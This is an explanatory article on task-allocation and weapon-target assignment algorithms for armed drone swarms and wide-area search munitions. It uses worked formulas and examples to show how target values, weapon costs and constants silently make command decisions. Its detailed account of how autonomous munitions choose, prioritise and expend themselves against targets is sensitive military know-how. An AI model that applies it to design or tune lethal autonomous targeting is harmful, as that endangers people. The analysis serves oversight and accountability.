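# Task allocation algorithms in drone groups and the command decisions they contain

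## What task allocation is and which decisions belong to a commander

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a group does which job, and in what order. Game theorists and operations researchers first studied it as the matching of workers to jobs, and roboticists adopted their methods when they began building teams of robots. In a group of military drones, the jobs include searching a sector, tracking a vehicle, relaying radio traffic and striking a target. The allocator is the software that computes the allocation, either on one machine or across the drones, by comparing the scores of possible allocations. Some of the numbers behind those scores represent judgements that armed forces otherwise expect from a commander, such as how much a target matters or which aircraft the force could do without.

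### An example with three drones

Suppose three armed drones, A, B and C, face a radar, a missile launcher and a supply truck. Each can attack one target. The drones carry different sensors and warheads and start from different places, so their chances of destroying each target differ.

| | Radar | Launcher | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Drone B | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Drone C | 40% | 30% | 80% |

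Someone has also given each target a value: 10 for the radar, 5 for the launcher and 4 for the truck. The allocator multiplies each target's value by the chance that the drone sent against it will succeed, then adds up the results. The highest-scoring of the six possible pairings sends A to the radar, B to the launcher and C to the truck, with a total of 9 + 2.5 + 3.2 = 14.7.

Suppose someone raises the launcher's value from 5 to 8 and changes nothing else. In the best pairing, A now goes to the launcher and B to the radar, while C stays on the truck. This scores 16.4, against 16.2 for the old pairing. The switch happens at a launcher value of 7.5. The radar is still the most valuable target, but its chance of surviving rises from 10% to 40%. Changing the value had the same effect as a commander telling the group to put its best drone on the launcher and accept worse odds on the radar, which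 everyone would have recognised as an order.

This example contains most of the field's vocabulary. A task is one of the jobs; Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define it as a subgoal that the group needs for its overall goal and can achieve independently of its other subgoals. The objective function is the formula that scores a possible allocation, here the sum of value times chance of success. The values 10, 5 and 4 are weights, which set how much each target counts relative to the others. A constraint is a rule that an allocation must obey whatever its score, such as one target per drone. A bid is the value or cost that a drone reports for taking a task, such as A's 9 for the radar, and many allocators assign tasks by comparing bids. An embedded command decision, such as the launcher's 8, is a choice that a commander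 would normally make but that a formula, constant or constraint in the allocator settles instead.

### What goes into the score

For m robots and n tasks, Gerkey and Matarić maximise

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ wⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 if it does not, wⱼ is the priority of task j, and Uᵢⱼ is the robot's utility for that task. Utility is the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, on one common scale. It is zero if the robot cannot do the task or if the cost exceeds the quality. They illustrate this with one robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10, and another that does it with quality 15 at cost 5. Both have a utility of 10, so the score gives no reason to choose between them. With robots mapping a building that is unremarkable. If the cost is the likely loss of an aircraft, the common scale is an exchange rate between aircraft and results, and somebody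 has to fix that rate before the subtraction can happen at all.

Gerkey and Matarić call an allocation "optimal" if no other can beat it given the information in the system, including any errors. Optimality in this sense is not evidence that the weights are right. They also warn that leaving out of the utility factors that people use to judge the result can have effects that are "detrimental, if not catastrophic". For example, if the utility has no term for munitions that will be needed the next day, nothing stops the allocator from using them.

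Scheduling adds further choices. Bobbio, Fliege and Martinez-Sykora, in *Distributed Task Assignment in a Swarm of UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), minimise the sum of pⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the lateness of task j and pⱼ is a positive weight for its importance. A task of importance 3 that finishes ten minutes late therefore counts the same as a task of importance 1 that finishes thirty minutes late. They make the earliest start time a hard constraint, which no plan may break, but they put the deadline into the objective function, so a plan can miss it and incur a penalty. This is a modelling convenience for parcel delivery, but if the task is to silence an air defence site before crewed aircraft arrive, the commander of those aircraft would want to know that the plan is allowed to miss the deadline.

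### Why software does the work

Three drones can be paired with three targets in six ways, which a person can check on paper. Ten drones and ten targets allow 3,628,800 pairings, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 billion billion, which would take a computer about 77 years to check at a billion per second. When each robot takes one task, the Hungarian method, which dates from 1955, finds the best pairing without checking them all. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the group's size, and Gerkey and Matarić used it to solve problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III.

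That shortcut no longer works once each drone needs a schedule of several tasks, or once several drones must combine on one task. Such problems are strongly NP-hard, so in practice no known method solves every case without computing time rising very steeply as the group grows. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) used an exact solver only to benchmark their own approximate method, and they limited their extensive tests to 20 robots because solving times grew so fast. Allocators for harder problems mostly look for a good allocation rather than the best one. A greedy rule repeatedly takes the robot-task pair with the highest utility. In the worst case, it reaches only half of the best score for a one-to-one assignment, though Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that it does very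 well on typical robot problems.

The other reasons to automate allocation are time and communications. Targets move, drones crash, new tasks turn up, and each change may require a new allocation. Bobbio and colleagues design for groups in which radio contact is costly or dangerous and some drones learn of a new task before others do. A human controller working over a slow link can hardly reassign tasks among twenty aircraft every time one drops out.

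### The standard classification

Gerkey and Matarić sorted allocation problems along three axes, and researchers still use their scheme. The first is whether a robot can do only one task at a time or several, as when a drone photographs a road while relaying radio signals. The second is whether a task needs one robot or several, as when one drone has to hold a laser on a target that another strikes. The third is timing. In instantaneous assignment, the allocator assigns the tasks it has now without planning for later ones. In time-extended assignment, it has more information, such as the full set of tasks to come or a model of how they will arrive, and it builds a schedule. The radar, launcher and truck example is the simplest case, with single-task robots, single-robot tasks and instantaneous assignment.

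The timing of assignments probably matters most for command. Gerkey and Matarić analyse a rule that gives each new task to the fittest available robot and never reassigns robots. Its score is always at least a third of the best score possible with all tasks known in advance, and no rule can guarantee more without reassigning robots or having a model of future tasks. A drone that destroys itself on impact cannot take another task, so the choice between using it on the target in view and keeping it for a better one depends on what the allocator's designers assumed, if anything, about targets not yet seen.

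Gerkey and Matarić's scheme assumes that tasks are independent and excludes ordering constraints, but military tasks nearly always depend on one another. A strike, for example, usually follows a search and precedes a damage check. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* criticizes this omission, and Sims (2022) describes later versions that add dependencies within one robot's schedule, dependencies between the schedules of different robots, and limits on time and order. Researchers have also come to use the scheme's labels more loosely. Rodriguez and colleagues class their robots as multi-task because each one visits a chain of locations in turn, but in the 2004 sense each is a single-task robot with a time-extended schedule.

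### Central and decentralized allocation

In central allocation, one machine collects the utilities of all the drones, computes the allocation and sends out the result. In decentralized allocation, the drones compute it among themselves by exchanging messages, often through an auction. Gerkey and Matarić thought the central approach was probably better for groups of fewer than about 200, since it generally runs faster. But for n robots it needs about n² messages to report every robot's utility for every task, while an auction sometimes needs fewer than n. Bobbio and colleagues list other weaknesses of central allocation: it requires complete communication with every drone, it puts the whole computing load on one unit, and the system fails if that unit fails.

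Some systems combine central and distributed allocation. In robot football, the players commonly broadcast their utility for each role, then all run the same central calculation in parallel. One team's program assigned roles in order of priority, giving each to the available robot with the highest utility for it.

Where the calculation runs does not determine who sets the values it uses. Twenty drones may allocate every task among themselves using a single table of target values that a staff officer loaded the night before. A central allocator at headquarters may also use values that no officer has ever looked at.

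### What doctrine gives to commanders

Doctrine is the officially approved principles that guide how armed forces act. Commanders also have legal duties in addition to doctrine. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility and accountability. Several decisions that NATO and US doctrine assign to the commander have counterparts in an allocator.

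Setting target priorities is the clearest example of a decision that belongs to a commander. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to them, and calls it a command function that needs the commander's oversight. Under this doctrine, a target's importance depends on how far it enables enemy capabilities that the commander has to affect. Without a link to the commander's objectives, targeting becomes mere "target servicing", the matching of available resources to targets. The Air Force also notes that target priorities change continually as the situation evolves. A weight fixed before take-off reflects the priorities at that time, and an allocator that keeps using it after they change can fairly be described as target servicing.

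According to NATO, the commander's attitude to risk determines how much risk is acceptable, and an attitude that is too timid or too bold can ruin an operation. Nations in a coalition may accept different levels of risk, and the acceptable level may change during an operation. An allocator can represent this judgement as a risk threshold, which is the allowed probability that a plan turns out worse than stated.

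NATO also expects commanders to assign and adjust tasks, establish which units support which, and allocate resources "to exploit opportunities and counter threats". These duties include deciding who plays which role. They also imply deciding which forces to expend and what to hold in reserve, because a commander can exploit a later opportunity only with something held back.

An allocation algorithm can determine whether a group keeps a reserve, even if nobody intended it to. Gerkey and Matarić's basic formula requires every robot to take exactly one task, so no robot stays behind unless someone lists waiting as a task. Rodriguez and colleagues minimise the total distance travelled, and in their optimal solution for ten robots and 25 tasks, some robots stay idle because using them would add distance. The idle robots look like a reserve, but nobody chose their number or purpose.

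Commanders also decide when to change the plan. NATO has them compare results with forecasts and modify their course of action when the situation changes, and it counts knowing whether and when to decide as part of deciding well. If an allocator recomputes at every new sensor reading, a programmer has already decided when to reconsider the plan.

### Delegation to staffs and subordinates

Commanders do little of this alone. In US practice, a team in the air operations center drafts the prioritized target list, the joint force commander approves all or part of it, and planners then assign forces to the targets. In a formal reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States recommended that the alliance model its own process on this one. NATO leaves much of the work of control to staffs. Under mission command, NATO's command philosophy, superiors explain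 what they want to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The US Air Force wants decision makers at every level to be able to act when they lose contact with higher headquarters. But NATO holds that responsibility stays with the human who exercises command and control, "despite automation".

A drone allocator's role is therefore closer to that of a staff officer or junior commander than to that of a general making each choice personally. It is arguably easier to inspect than a human officer, since its priorities are set by weights that anyone with access can read, unlike a lieutenant's sense of priorities.

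The comparison is limited because a subordinate receives the mission's purpose along with the task and can fall back on it when the plan fails, while a weight of 8 doesn't include the reason for it. An allocator like the one in the example also needs quantities, which a ranked target list doesn't provide. The ranking in the example (radar, launcher, truck) was the same before and after the change, so a commander who approved it would have approved both allocations without knowing it. Whoever turned the ranks into 10, 8 and 4 chose between the two allocations.

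### Three questions to ask of an allocator

A commander or a targeting staff may have set the number, but so may a contractor's engineer or a researcher who needed some value to make a simulation run.

A screen that shows drone A heading for the launcher does not show the 8, or that a 7 would have sent A to the radar. NATO tells commanders and planners to understand any biases their tools introduce, which is hard when the bias is a constant in source code.

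Changing a setting during the mission requires a working link, software that accepts a new value in flight, and the authority to enter one. That authority may rest with someone far above the operator. In NATO operations, commanders at any level may request a change to the rules of engagement (the orders stating when, where and against what force may be used), but only the North Atlantic Council can authorise it. The operator ought not to be able to change a constraint that encodes such a rule, but probably ought to be able to change the value assigned to a launcher.

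## Weapon-target assignment: how target values and weapon costs set priorities

In the example of the radar, launcher and truck, every target received exactly one drone. Commanders often want several weapons on an important target and none on a minor one. The weapon-target assignment problem allows for this by distributing a stock of weapons over a list of targets so that the surviving targets have the lowest possible total value on average. The target values determine which drone goes where and which targets the group leaves alone. If the formula also assigns a cost to using a weapon, values and costs together determine how many drones the force uses.

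### Origins and difficulty

The problem dates from the 1950s. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, described it as closely related to the problem of matching workers to jobs. It differs because chance makes the score nonlinear, so the effects of two weapons on one target do not simply add up. Manne showed that a linear program, a simpler kind of optimisation problem, would ordinarily come close to the right answer. DenBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959) published a method for maximising the expected value of the targets destroyed when the values of the targets are "assumed known". Algorithms published in 2026 still start from that assumption.

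If all the weapons are identical, a greedy rule finds the best allocation by assigning them one at a time, each to the target where it adds most. The problem is much harder with mixed weapons. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so it is hard in the same way as scheduling several tasks per drone. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), on a planned American defence against ballistic missiles, gave this as the reason for using heuristics (approximate methods). Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003) that no exact method could yet handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved problems with up to 80 of each exactly, and came very close to the optimum for 200 of each within seconds. A single computer with all the data can therefore now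 assign a few dozen drones without serious difficulty.

### The formula, term by term

Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, use a version of the formula that includes the cost of weapons. With i standing for a weapon and j for a target, the allocator looks for the lowest value of

J = Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the cost of using weapon i. The symbol Π means the product of the terms after it.

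The product is the chance that a target survives everything sent against it. If two drones each have a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, its chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This assumes the drones succeed or fail independently. If one decoy would fool both, the target's chance of survival could be as high as 0.4. Multiplying the survival chance by the target's value gives the value expected to survive, and the first sum adds this up over all targets.

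The second sum adds the cost of every weapon used. The formula has no conversion factor between the two sums, so whoever sets these costs also decides how large a result justifies using a drone.

Ahuja and colleagues use the classical formula, which has only the first sum. Every extra weapon with some chance of success lowers the expected surviving value, so holding one back never improves the score, and only the stock of weapons limits how many are used.

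### A worked example

In a simple example, identical drones can attack two targets, and each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying the target it attacks. The marginal gain is how much one more drone improves the score, here before subtracting the drone's cost. The first drone sent against a target worth 10 reduces its expected surviving value by 6 points, to 4. The second removes 60% of the remaining 4 points, or 2.4, and the third removes 0.96.

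| Value of target | Gain from first drone | Gain from second drone | Gain from third drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

Suppose the group has two drones of negligible cost, and the first target is worth 10. If the second target is worth 5, the second drone gains 3.0 by attacking it and 2.4 by joining the first drone, so each target gets one drone. If the second target is worth only 3, attacking it gains 1.8, so both drones go to the first target and the second is left alone. The assignment switches when the second target is worth 4.

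If the group has a third drone and the second target's value returns to 5, the best use of the extra drone is a second attack on the first target, which adds 2.4. The allocator therefore sends it only if its cost is below 2.4. At a cost of 2.3 the group uses all three drones, and at 2.5 it uses two and keeps one.

The nth drone is worth sending at a target when w × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than c, where w is the target's value, p is the kill probability and c is the cost of a drone. With a kill probability of 0.6, a target has to be worth about 1.7 times the cost of a drone to receive one, 4.2 times to receive two, 10.4 times to receive three and 26 times to receive four. The ratio of value to cost therefore determines how much force to use on a target of a given importance, which a commander would recognise as a command decision. Only the cost term in this formula can keep a drone in reserve.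 Munitions that search for their own targets face the same choice with less information, because they may not have found the better target yet.

Only the ratio of target value to drone cost matters, so changing the scale of one without the other can greatly change how many drones are assigned. Suppose a staff that has always scored targets out of 10 starts scoring them out of 100, and nobody updates the drone's cost of 2. The algorithm used to assign three drones in total to the two targets. At their new values of 100 and 50, it assigns seven, if the group has that many. The same change of scale would make no difference in the classical formula, which has no costs.

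### How Distributed Marginal Return works

Mammadov and colleagues designed Distributed Marginal Return (DMR) so that a group can minimise J without a central computer. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group funded the work and employs two of the four researchers. Each drone knows the kill probabilities and costs of its own weapons. The drones share a list of targets, with an identifier and a value for each. The design also keeps radio traffic low, because an enemy can locate a drone from its transmissions.

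The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Every drone holds the same record of the current assignment, which is empty at first.
2. For each of its weapons, the drone works out how much J would fall if the weapon went to each target in turn, or if it dropped the target it has. It keeps the changes that lower J and ranks them. These are its bids, and each bid states the weapon, the new target, the previous target if there was one, the kill probability, the cost and the reduction in J, which Mammadov and colleagues call the marginal return.
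3. The drones send their bids to their neighbours, which relay them until every drone has all the bids.
4. Each drone merges the bids into one ranked list and accepts the highest. It then deletes the bids that conflict with it, meaning any other bid for the same weapon and any bid that involves either of the same targets. It accepts the highest bid left, and continues until the list is empty.
5. The drones recalculate their bids from the new assignment and start another round. They stop when nobody has a bid to make, or after a number of rounds that the user has set.

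All the drones apply the same rules to the same list, so they arrive at the same assignment as long as they break ties the same way.

Several bids can safely be accepted at once if they involve different targets and different weapons. J is a sum of terms, one for each target, made up of the target's expected surviving value and the cost of the weapons sent against it. Moving one weapon changes at most two terms. Bids that share no targets or weapons change different terms, so their combined gain is exactly the sum of their separate gains. Mammadov and colleagues prove this for any number of non-conflicting bids. The gains from two bids on the same target do not add up this way. Two drones that each expect to gain 6 from attacking the target worth 10 would together gain 8.4 rather than 12.

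In the example, drones A, B and C each carry one weapon with a cost of 1, and the targets are worth 10 and 5, so J starts at 15. In the first round, all three drones bid 5 for the first target (a gain of 6 minus the cost) and 2 for the second. If ties go in alphabetical order, the group accepts A's bid for the first target and deletes every other bid that involves A or that target. It then accepts B's bid for the second target, now the highest, which empties the list and lowers J to 8. In the second round, C bids 1.4 to join A and 0.2 to join B, while A and B have nothing to gain by moving. C joins A, J falls to 6.6, and no drone bids in the third round. If C's weapon had cost 2.5, C would not have bid in the second round and would have stayed in reserve.

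DMR adapts an earlier consensus-based auction in which drones exchange bids until they agree on a single winner for each target, so no target gets a second weapon. DMR can assign several weapons to one target because each new round of bids accounts for the damage that the weapons already assigned are likely to do.

However, each round can add at most one weapon to any target, so the number of rounds also limits the number of weapons per target. A user who stops the algorithm after two rounds to reduce radio emissions has decided that no target will receive more than two weapons. If each weapon has a kill probability of 0.6, no target's chance of destruction can exceed 84%, however valuable the target is.

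### What the simulations tested

Mammadov and colleagues compared DMR with the consensus-based auction, which they adapted by treating each weapon as a separate bidder, and with GRAPE, a method based on game theory in which the group accepts changes from only one drone at a time. They generated 100 random problems with 1 to 30 targets, 1 to 15 drones and 1 to 10 weapons per drone, ran each method for up to six rounds of communication, and recorded J after every round. DMR had the lowest median J after every round. Across the experiments, it usually reached in one round a score that the other methods approached only after three to six.

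A second experiment used 100 problems with two to five targets and at most nine weapons, few enough for a computer to check every possible allocation. DMR's median score nearly matched the optimum within one or two rounds. The team then varied the numbers of targets, drones and weapons separately, and DMR performed best each time.

The comparison with the auction is uneven, as Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge, because the auction cannot send two weapons to one target. GRAPE can, so it is the fairer test. Counting rounds also makes any method that waits for complete information look better than it is. In DMR, a drone cannot process the bids until it has received them from every other drone, yet the design assumes that it does not know how many others there are. The paper doesn't explain how a drone would know it had heard from all of them.

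The simulations used randomly generated target values and kill probabilities, so they could not test whether the formula matches anyone's priorities.

### The numbers that DMR takes as given

DMR needs a list of targets, a value for each, the kill probabilities, the weapon costs and the maximum number of rounds. Mammadov and colleagues define a target's value as its "strategic importance" but propose no procedure for setting it. They also do not give the range of weapon costs in their simulations, although the ratio of value to cost controls how many weapons the group uses.

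Target values are easier to check than weapon costs because every drone carries the same list of values, while each drone stores only its own cost and shares it when it bids. If two contractors had set their costs on different scales, the group would tend to expend the drones with the lower numbers first, even though nobody in command had chosen that order.

Changing a target's value in flight looks feasible, because the drones recalculate their bids in every round. But the new value would have to reach all of them, or they would compare bids based on different values. Mammadov and colleagues also plan to add sensor networks for "adaptive target prioritization", which presumably means software would revise the target values during the mission.

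J contains no term for harm to anything except the targets, although the paper's introduction credits advanced algorithms of this kind with minimising collateral damage. A planner who wants to avoid such harm would have to take certain targets off the list, forbid certain weapon-target pairings or adjust the values by hand.

### How the choice of formula changes the allocation

The same drones running the same search method can also behave quite differently if someone changes the formula. In *Cooperative Control Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, a doctoral thesis funded by the US Air Force, Volle (2018) objects that the classical problem gives each target a value "expressed in arbitrary units", whereas planners typically specify a desired probability of destroying it. Volle's version sets such a probability as the goal for each target, and exceeding it brings no extra credit.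 When there are enough drones to meet all the goals, the exact allocation matters little. Volle proposes three cost functions for when there are too few.

The Sufficiency Threshold function gives each target a penalty based on its shortfall, the desired kill probability minus the one achieved. The penalty is the shortfall divided by (1 − desired probability)^ω, where an operator can tune ω. The Enforced Tiering function sorts targets into priority tiers and leaves each tier out until every target in the tiers above it has reached its goal. The tiers can be based on the desired probabilities or something else, such as geographical regions. Under the Completion function, each drone calculates how many more drones like itself a target would need to reach its goal, and picks the target that needs the fewest.

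Volle's main simulations have nine targets, three with a goal of 90%, three with 80% and three with 70%. Each drone has a kill probability of 0.5. If ω is 1, the tiers follow the goals and no drones are lost on the way, twelve drones would divide as follows.

| Cost function | Three targets with a 90% goal | Three targets with an 80% goal | Three targets with a 70% goal | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
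| Sufficiency Threshold | 2 drones each (75%) | 1 drone each (50%) | 1 drone each (50%) | 0 |
| Enforced Tiering | 4 drones each (94%) | None | None | 3 |
| Completion | None | 3 drones on each of two targets (88%) | 2 drones each (75%) | 5 |

A commander could reasonably want any of these allocations. The first damages the enemy widely, the second makes sure of the most important targets, and the third removes as many targets as possible but leaves the three with the highest goals untouched. All three formulas received the same goals, so a commander cannot predict the allocation from the goals alone.

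Volle ran 50 simulations at each ratio of drones to targets, this time with some drones lost in flight, and calculated the kill probabilities ten seconds in, before any drone had struck. With the Sufficiency Threshold function and ω at 1, the 90% targets needed about 2.8 drones per target to reach their goal on average. Raising ω to 2.5 reduced this to 2.3, and Enforced Tiering needed about 1.2. The Completion function met the most goals at every ratio. Both it and Enforced Tiering met more goals than the classical formula when there were fewer than about three drones per target.

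Strict tiers can waste drones. In one of Volle's examples, the goal is a 90% kill probability for a top-tier target and 50% for a second-tier target. Three drones have kill probabilities of 89%, 50% and 10%. The strongest drone is assigned to the top target but falls one percentage point short of the goal, so Enforced Tiering sends the 50% drone there too, and the second target gets only the 10% drone. The Sufficiency Threshold function instead sends the 50% drone to the second target and adds the 10% drone to the top target, which meets both goals.

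The Sufficiency Threshold function gives priority to targets with higher desired probabilities, because it divides by (1 − desired probability). A target with a 90% goal gets a weight of 10, and one with a 70% goal gets 3.3. With ω at 2.5, the weights are about 316 and 20. A planner might ask for 90% because a damaged but working radar would still be dangerous, without meaning that the radar matters three or sixteen times as much as a target with a 70% goal. Volle intends this effect and treats the desired probability as a measure of priority, but the planner would need to know that.

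An operator could choose the function and ω before the mission. Volle assumes that the drones receive the goals just before the engagement and that the goals then stay fixed, while the drones keep choosing targets "with minimal or no operator oversight".

### Are weights clearer than a verbal order?

The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) makes a case for explicit numbers, saying that models force the people involved to state their "objectives, values, and assumptions explicitly". The two-target example supports this because, once the other inputs are fixed, values of 10 and 5 determine whether the second target receives a drone. A ranking alone would leave that open. Staff can also run the allocator beforehand to see the result.

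But the other inputs may change. Suppose there are two drones and two targets, with values of 10 and 5, and analysts lower the drones' kill probability from 0.6 to 0.4. With one drone assigned to the first target, the other now adds an expected value of 2.0 if sent to the second target and 2.4 if sent to the first, so both go to the first. The second target no longer gets a drone, even though the target values are the same. A commander who had approved those values could not have predicted this from them alone.

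Words can also express relationships that a list of weights leaves out. Volle cites a classification by Matlin that separates targets with a numerical value of their own from targets whose value depends on others. An anti-aircraft battery may be worth destroying only because it protects a bridge, but in the weapon-target formula it keeps its value after the bridge is destroyed. The 1998 guide notes that many value choices in targeting are easy to describe in words but extremely difficult to express mathematically.

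In another of the guide's examples, the arithmetic obscures a stated priority. Planners attacking an airfield give 50 points to destroying aircraft, 30 to closing the runway and 20 to destroying support facilities. They then divide each category into elements, such as fuel and ammunition, and correct for the different number of elements in each category. After the correction, the runway elements total 857 and so do the support elements, so an attack certain to destroy all the support facilities would score the same as one certain to achieve both runway aims. The calculation is defensible because the average element still reflects the planners' ratio, but someone who had seen only the original points would probably expect the runway to count for more.

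It can also be unclear whose priorities the target values represent. For an annual Air Force analysis, several analysts independently valued targets relative to a tank platoon, which was fixed at 1, and the final value was a weighted geometric mean of their answers. If two analysts with equal weight valued a radar at 2 and 8 platoons, the method would give 4, which neither analyst gave. The analysis used separate values for the first ten days of a war, the next twenty and the rest, to allow for changing priorities.

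More recent US Army doctrine, *Army Targeting* (2023), brings back a standard list of desired effects to improve "the ability to articulate intent". A commander can use a standard term to tell a subordinate what should happen to a target, which a numerical weight such as 5 does not convey.

Weights are clearer than a verbal order to someone who can run the allocator, but less clear to someone who can only read the list. A commander would learn more from the thresholds at which the allocation changes. In the two-drone example, the second target loses its drone if its value falls below 4, or if the value stays at 5 and the kill probability falls below 0.5. Both conditions are short enough for a briefing, and a commander could object to either without knowing the formula.

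## Wide-area search munitions: which drone searches and which is expended

Someone has to enter a drone's cost into the weapon-target formula. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who worked from 2001 to 2003 on munitions that find their own targets, instead valued a munition by how much more searching it could do with its remaining fuel.

Wide-area search munitions are small jet-powered aircraft that a larger aircraft releases in groups. Each carries about half an hour of fuel. Nobody knows beforehand how many targets the area holds or where they are. Each munition can search, look again at a suspicious object to classify it, attack a target, or check the damage after another munition's attack. An attack destroys the munition and leaves the group with one fewer searcher. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen,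 2001) named Lockheed Martin's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) as the Air Force's main weapon of this kind in laboratory development.

### One network, solved on every munition

Schumacher, Chandler and Rasmussen (2002), in *Task Allocation for Wide Area Search Munitions*, treat the allocation as a flow through a network. Each munition supplies one unit of flow, which has to reach a single exit, and the route it takes determines the munition's job. The direct route to the exit means that the munition keeps searching. Every other route passes through an object that the group has found:

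- If the group has identified the object with at least 90% confidence, a munition can attack it.
- If confidence is below 90%, a munition can fly over for another look.
- If the object is a target under attack, a munition can assess the damage.

The network includes a route only if the munition has enough fuel for it. Each route has a score, and the allocator picks the combination with the highest total. The network's structure guarantees a best solution in whole numbers, so each munition is assigned entirely to searching or to attacking. The calculation also needs little enough computing power to run on a disposable weapon's processor.

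The munitions share their target information and their scores, and each one solves the whole problem itself, so the group needs no leader. They solve it again whenever they find a new target or a known one changes status.

An earlier version of the model sent only one munition to a target at a time, so no munition set off to check the damage until the attack was over. In the 2002 version, the software enters each identified target twice, once for the attack and once for the check, so two munitions can set off together. This also builds in a tactical decision, because each target can be assigned only one attacker at a time. A commander who wanted two warheads to hit a launcher at once could not arrange this by raising the launcher's value.

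### What each job scores

The following formulas give the scores. V is the target's value, Vmax is the highest value of any target, T is the munition's remaining flight time and T₀ is its maximum flight time of 30 minutes. D is the time a detour takes, including the return to searching. The last column gives the scores for a munition that has 15 minutes left and is the closest munition to a target worth 10, the highest value of any target. In this example, the detour takes two minutes and every probability is 0.9.

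| Job | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Vmax × T/T₀ | 5.0 |
| Classify | P(classification succeeds) × P(kill) × V + Vmax × (T − D)/T₀ | 12.4 |
| Attack | P(identification correct) × P(kill) × V × shortest arrival time/own arrival time | 8.1 |
| Assess damage | P(assessment succeeds) × P(target survived) × P(identification correct) × V + Vmax × (T − D)/T₀ | 5.1 |

Classifying scores highest because its score includes the value of the attack it may lead to, and the munition can resume searching afterwards. The attack formula has no search term because attacking destroys the munition. Damage assessment is worth little when the warhead is reliable. It justifies a detour of up to 2.4 minutes at a kill probability of 0.9 and up to about 12 minutes at 0.5.

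The search score depends only on the highest target value and the remaining fuel, so it is the same over a valley where a pilot saw a missile battery that morning as over ground the group has already searched. Taking munitions off their search paths can also leave gaps in the coverage, which Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge but do not try to correct.

### The sacrifice rule

Suppose two munitions are equally close to an identified target worth 10, and the probabilities of correct identification and of a kill are both 0.9. Attacking with either munition would score 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. One has 10 minutes of flight left, so its continued search is worth 3.3. The other has 20 minutes left, so its search is worth 6.7. The allocator expends the munition with 10 minutes left, because that gives a total of 8.1 + 6.7 = 14.8, while expending the other gives 8.1 + 3.3 = 11.4.

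A munition's cost therefore falls by one point every three minutes and reaches zero when the fuel runs out. Schumacher and colleagues wanted munitions low on fuel to make the attacks and those with more fuel to do the other jobs. Many commanders would probably make the same choice, but the formulas also include several other choices that commanders might make differently.

One command decision in the algorithm is how far out of its way the emptier munition should go. The emptier munition's attack score is lower if the other munition is closer. In this example, the allocator switches to the fuller one when the emptier one would take more than about 1.7 times as long to arrive. That threshold follows from the fuel levels, the probabilities and the decision to make the search score fall linearly, and nobody chose it.

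Another decision is whether to attack early in the flight. A munition with full tanks scores 10 for searching and 8.1 for attacking the most valuable target. Attacking scores higher only when less than 24.3 minutes of fuel remain, so a group that found a missile launcher in its first five minutes would leave it and keep searching. For a target worth 7, the limit is 17 minutes.

The munitions become much less selective late in the flight. In the last 2.4 minutes, even a target worth 1 justifies an attack, because further search is worth almost nothing by then. The formula assigns no value to letting a munition run out of fuel unused. Hitting the wrong object also counts as no worse than missing, since a mistaken identification only lowers the expected gain.

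The time limits matter more because the allocator runs only when new information arrives. In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Dunkel (2002) pointed out that the group might find a low-priority target early, leave it to continue searching, and then find nothing else. With no new information to trigger another calculation, the munitions would fly until they ran out of fuel and never return to the target. Dunkel added a timer that reruns the allocation at regular intervals.

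### The simulation and the 1.05 factor

Schumacher and colleagues tested the allocator on eight munitions flying up and down a rectangular area, with 15 of their 30 minutes of flight left. The paper's abstract, conclusions and a table give the number of targets as three, but its description of the simulation gives five. The table lists two targets worth 10 and one worth 7, and Schumacher and colleagues don't explain where these values come from. The munitions found, classified, attacked and verified every target. The run began halfway through the flight, so it left out the early period, when the formulas hold munitions back from attacking.

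Three times in the first run, munitions left their search paths to attack and then turned back before arriving, which wasted fuel. They turned back because small differences in the calculated length of a flight path changed the best allocation. The second run multiplied the score of a job by 1.05 for any munition that already had it, and every munition kept its assignment.

For an attack scoring 8.1, the factor adds 5%, or about 0.4 points, which equals the score for 73 seconds of searching. A second munition at the same distance would take over the attack only if it had at least 73 seconds' less fuel than the first. The factor therefore determines how readily the group changes its plan. It worked in one run, but Schumacher and colleagues say that evaluating it properly would take many randomised runs.

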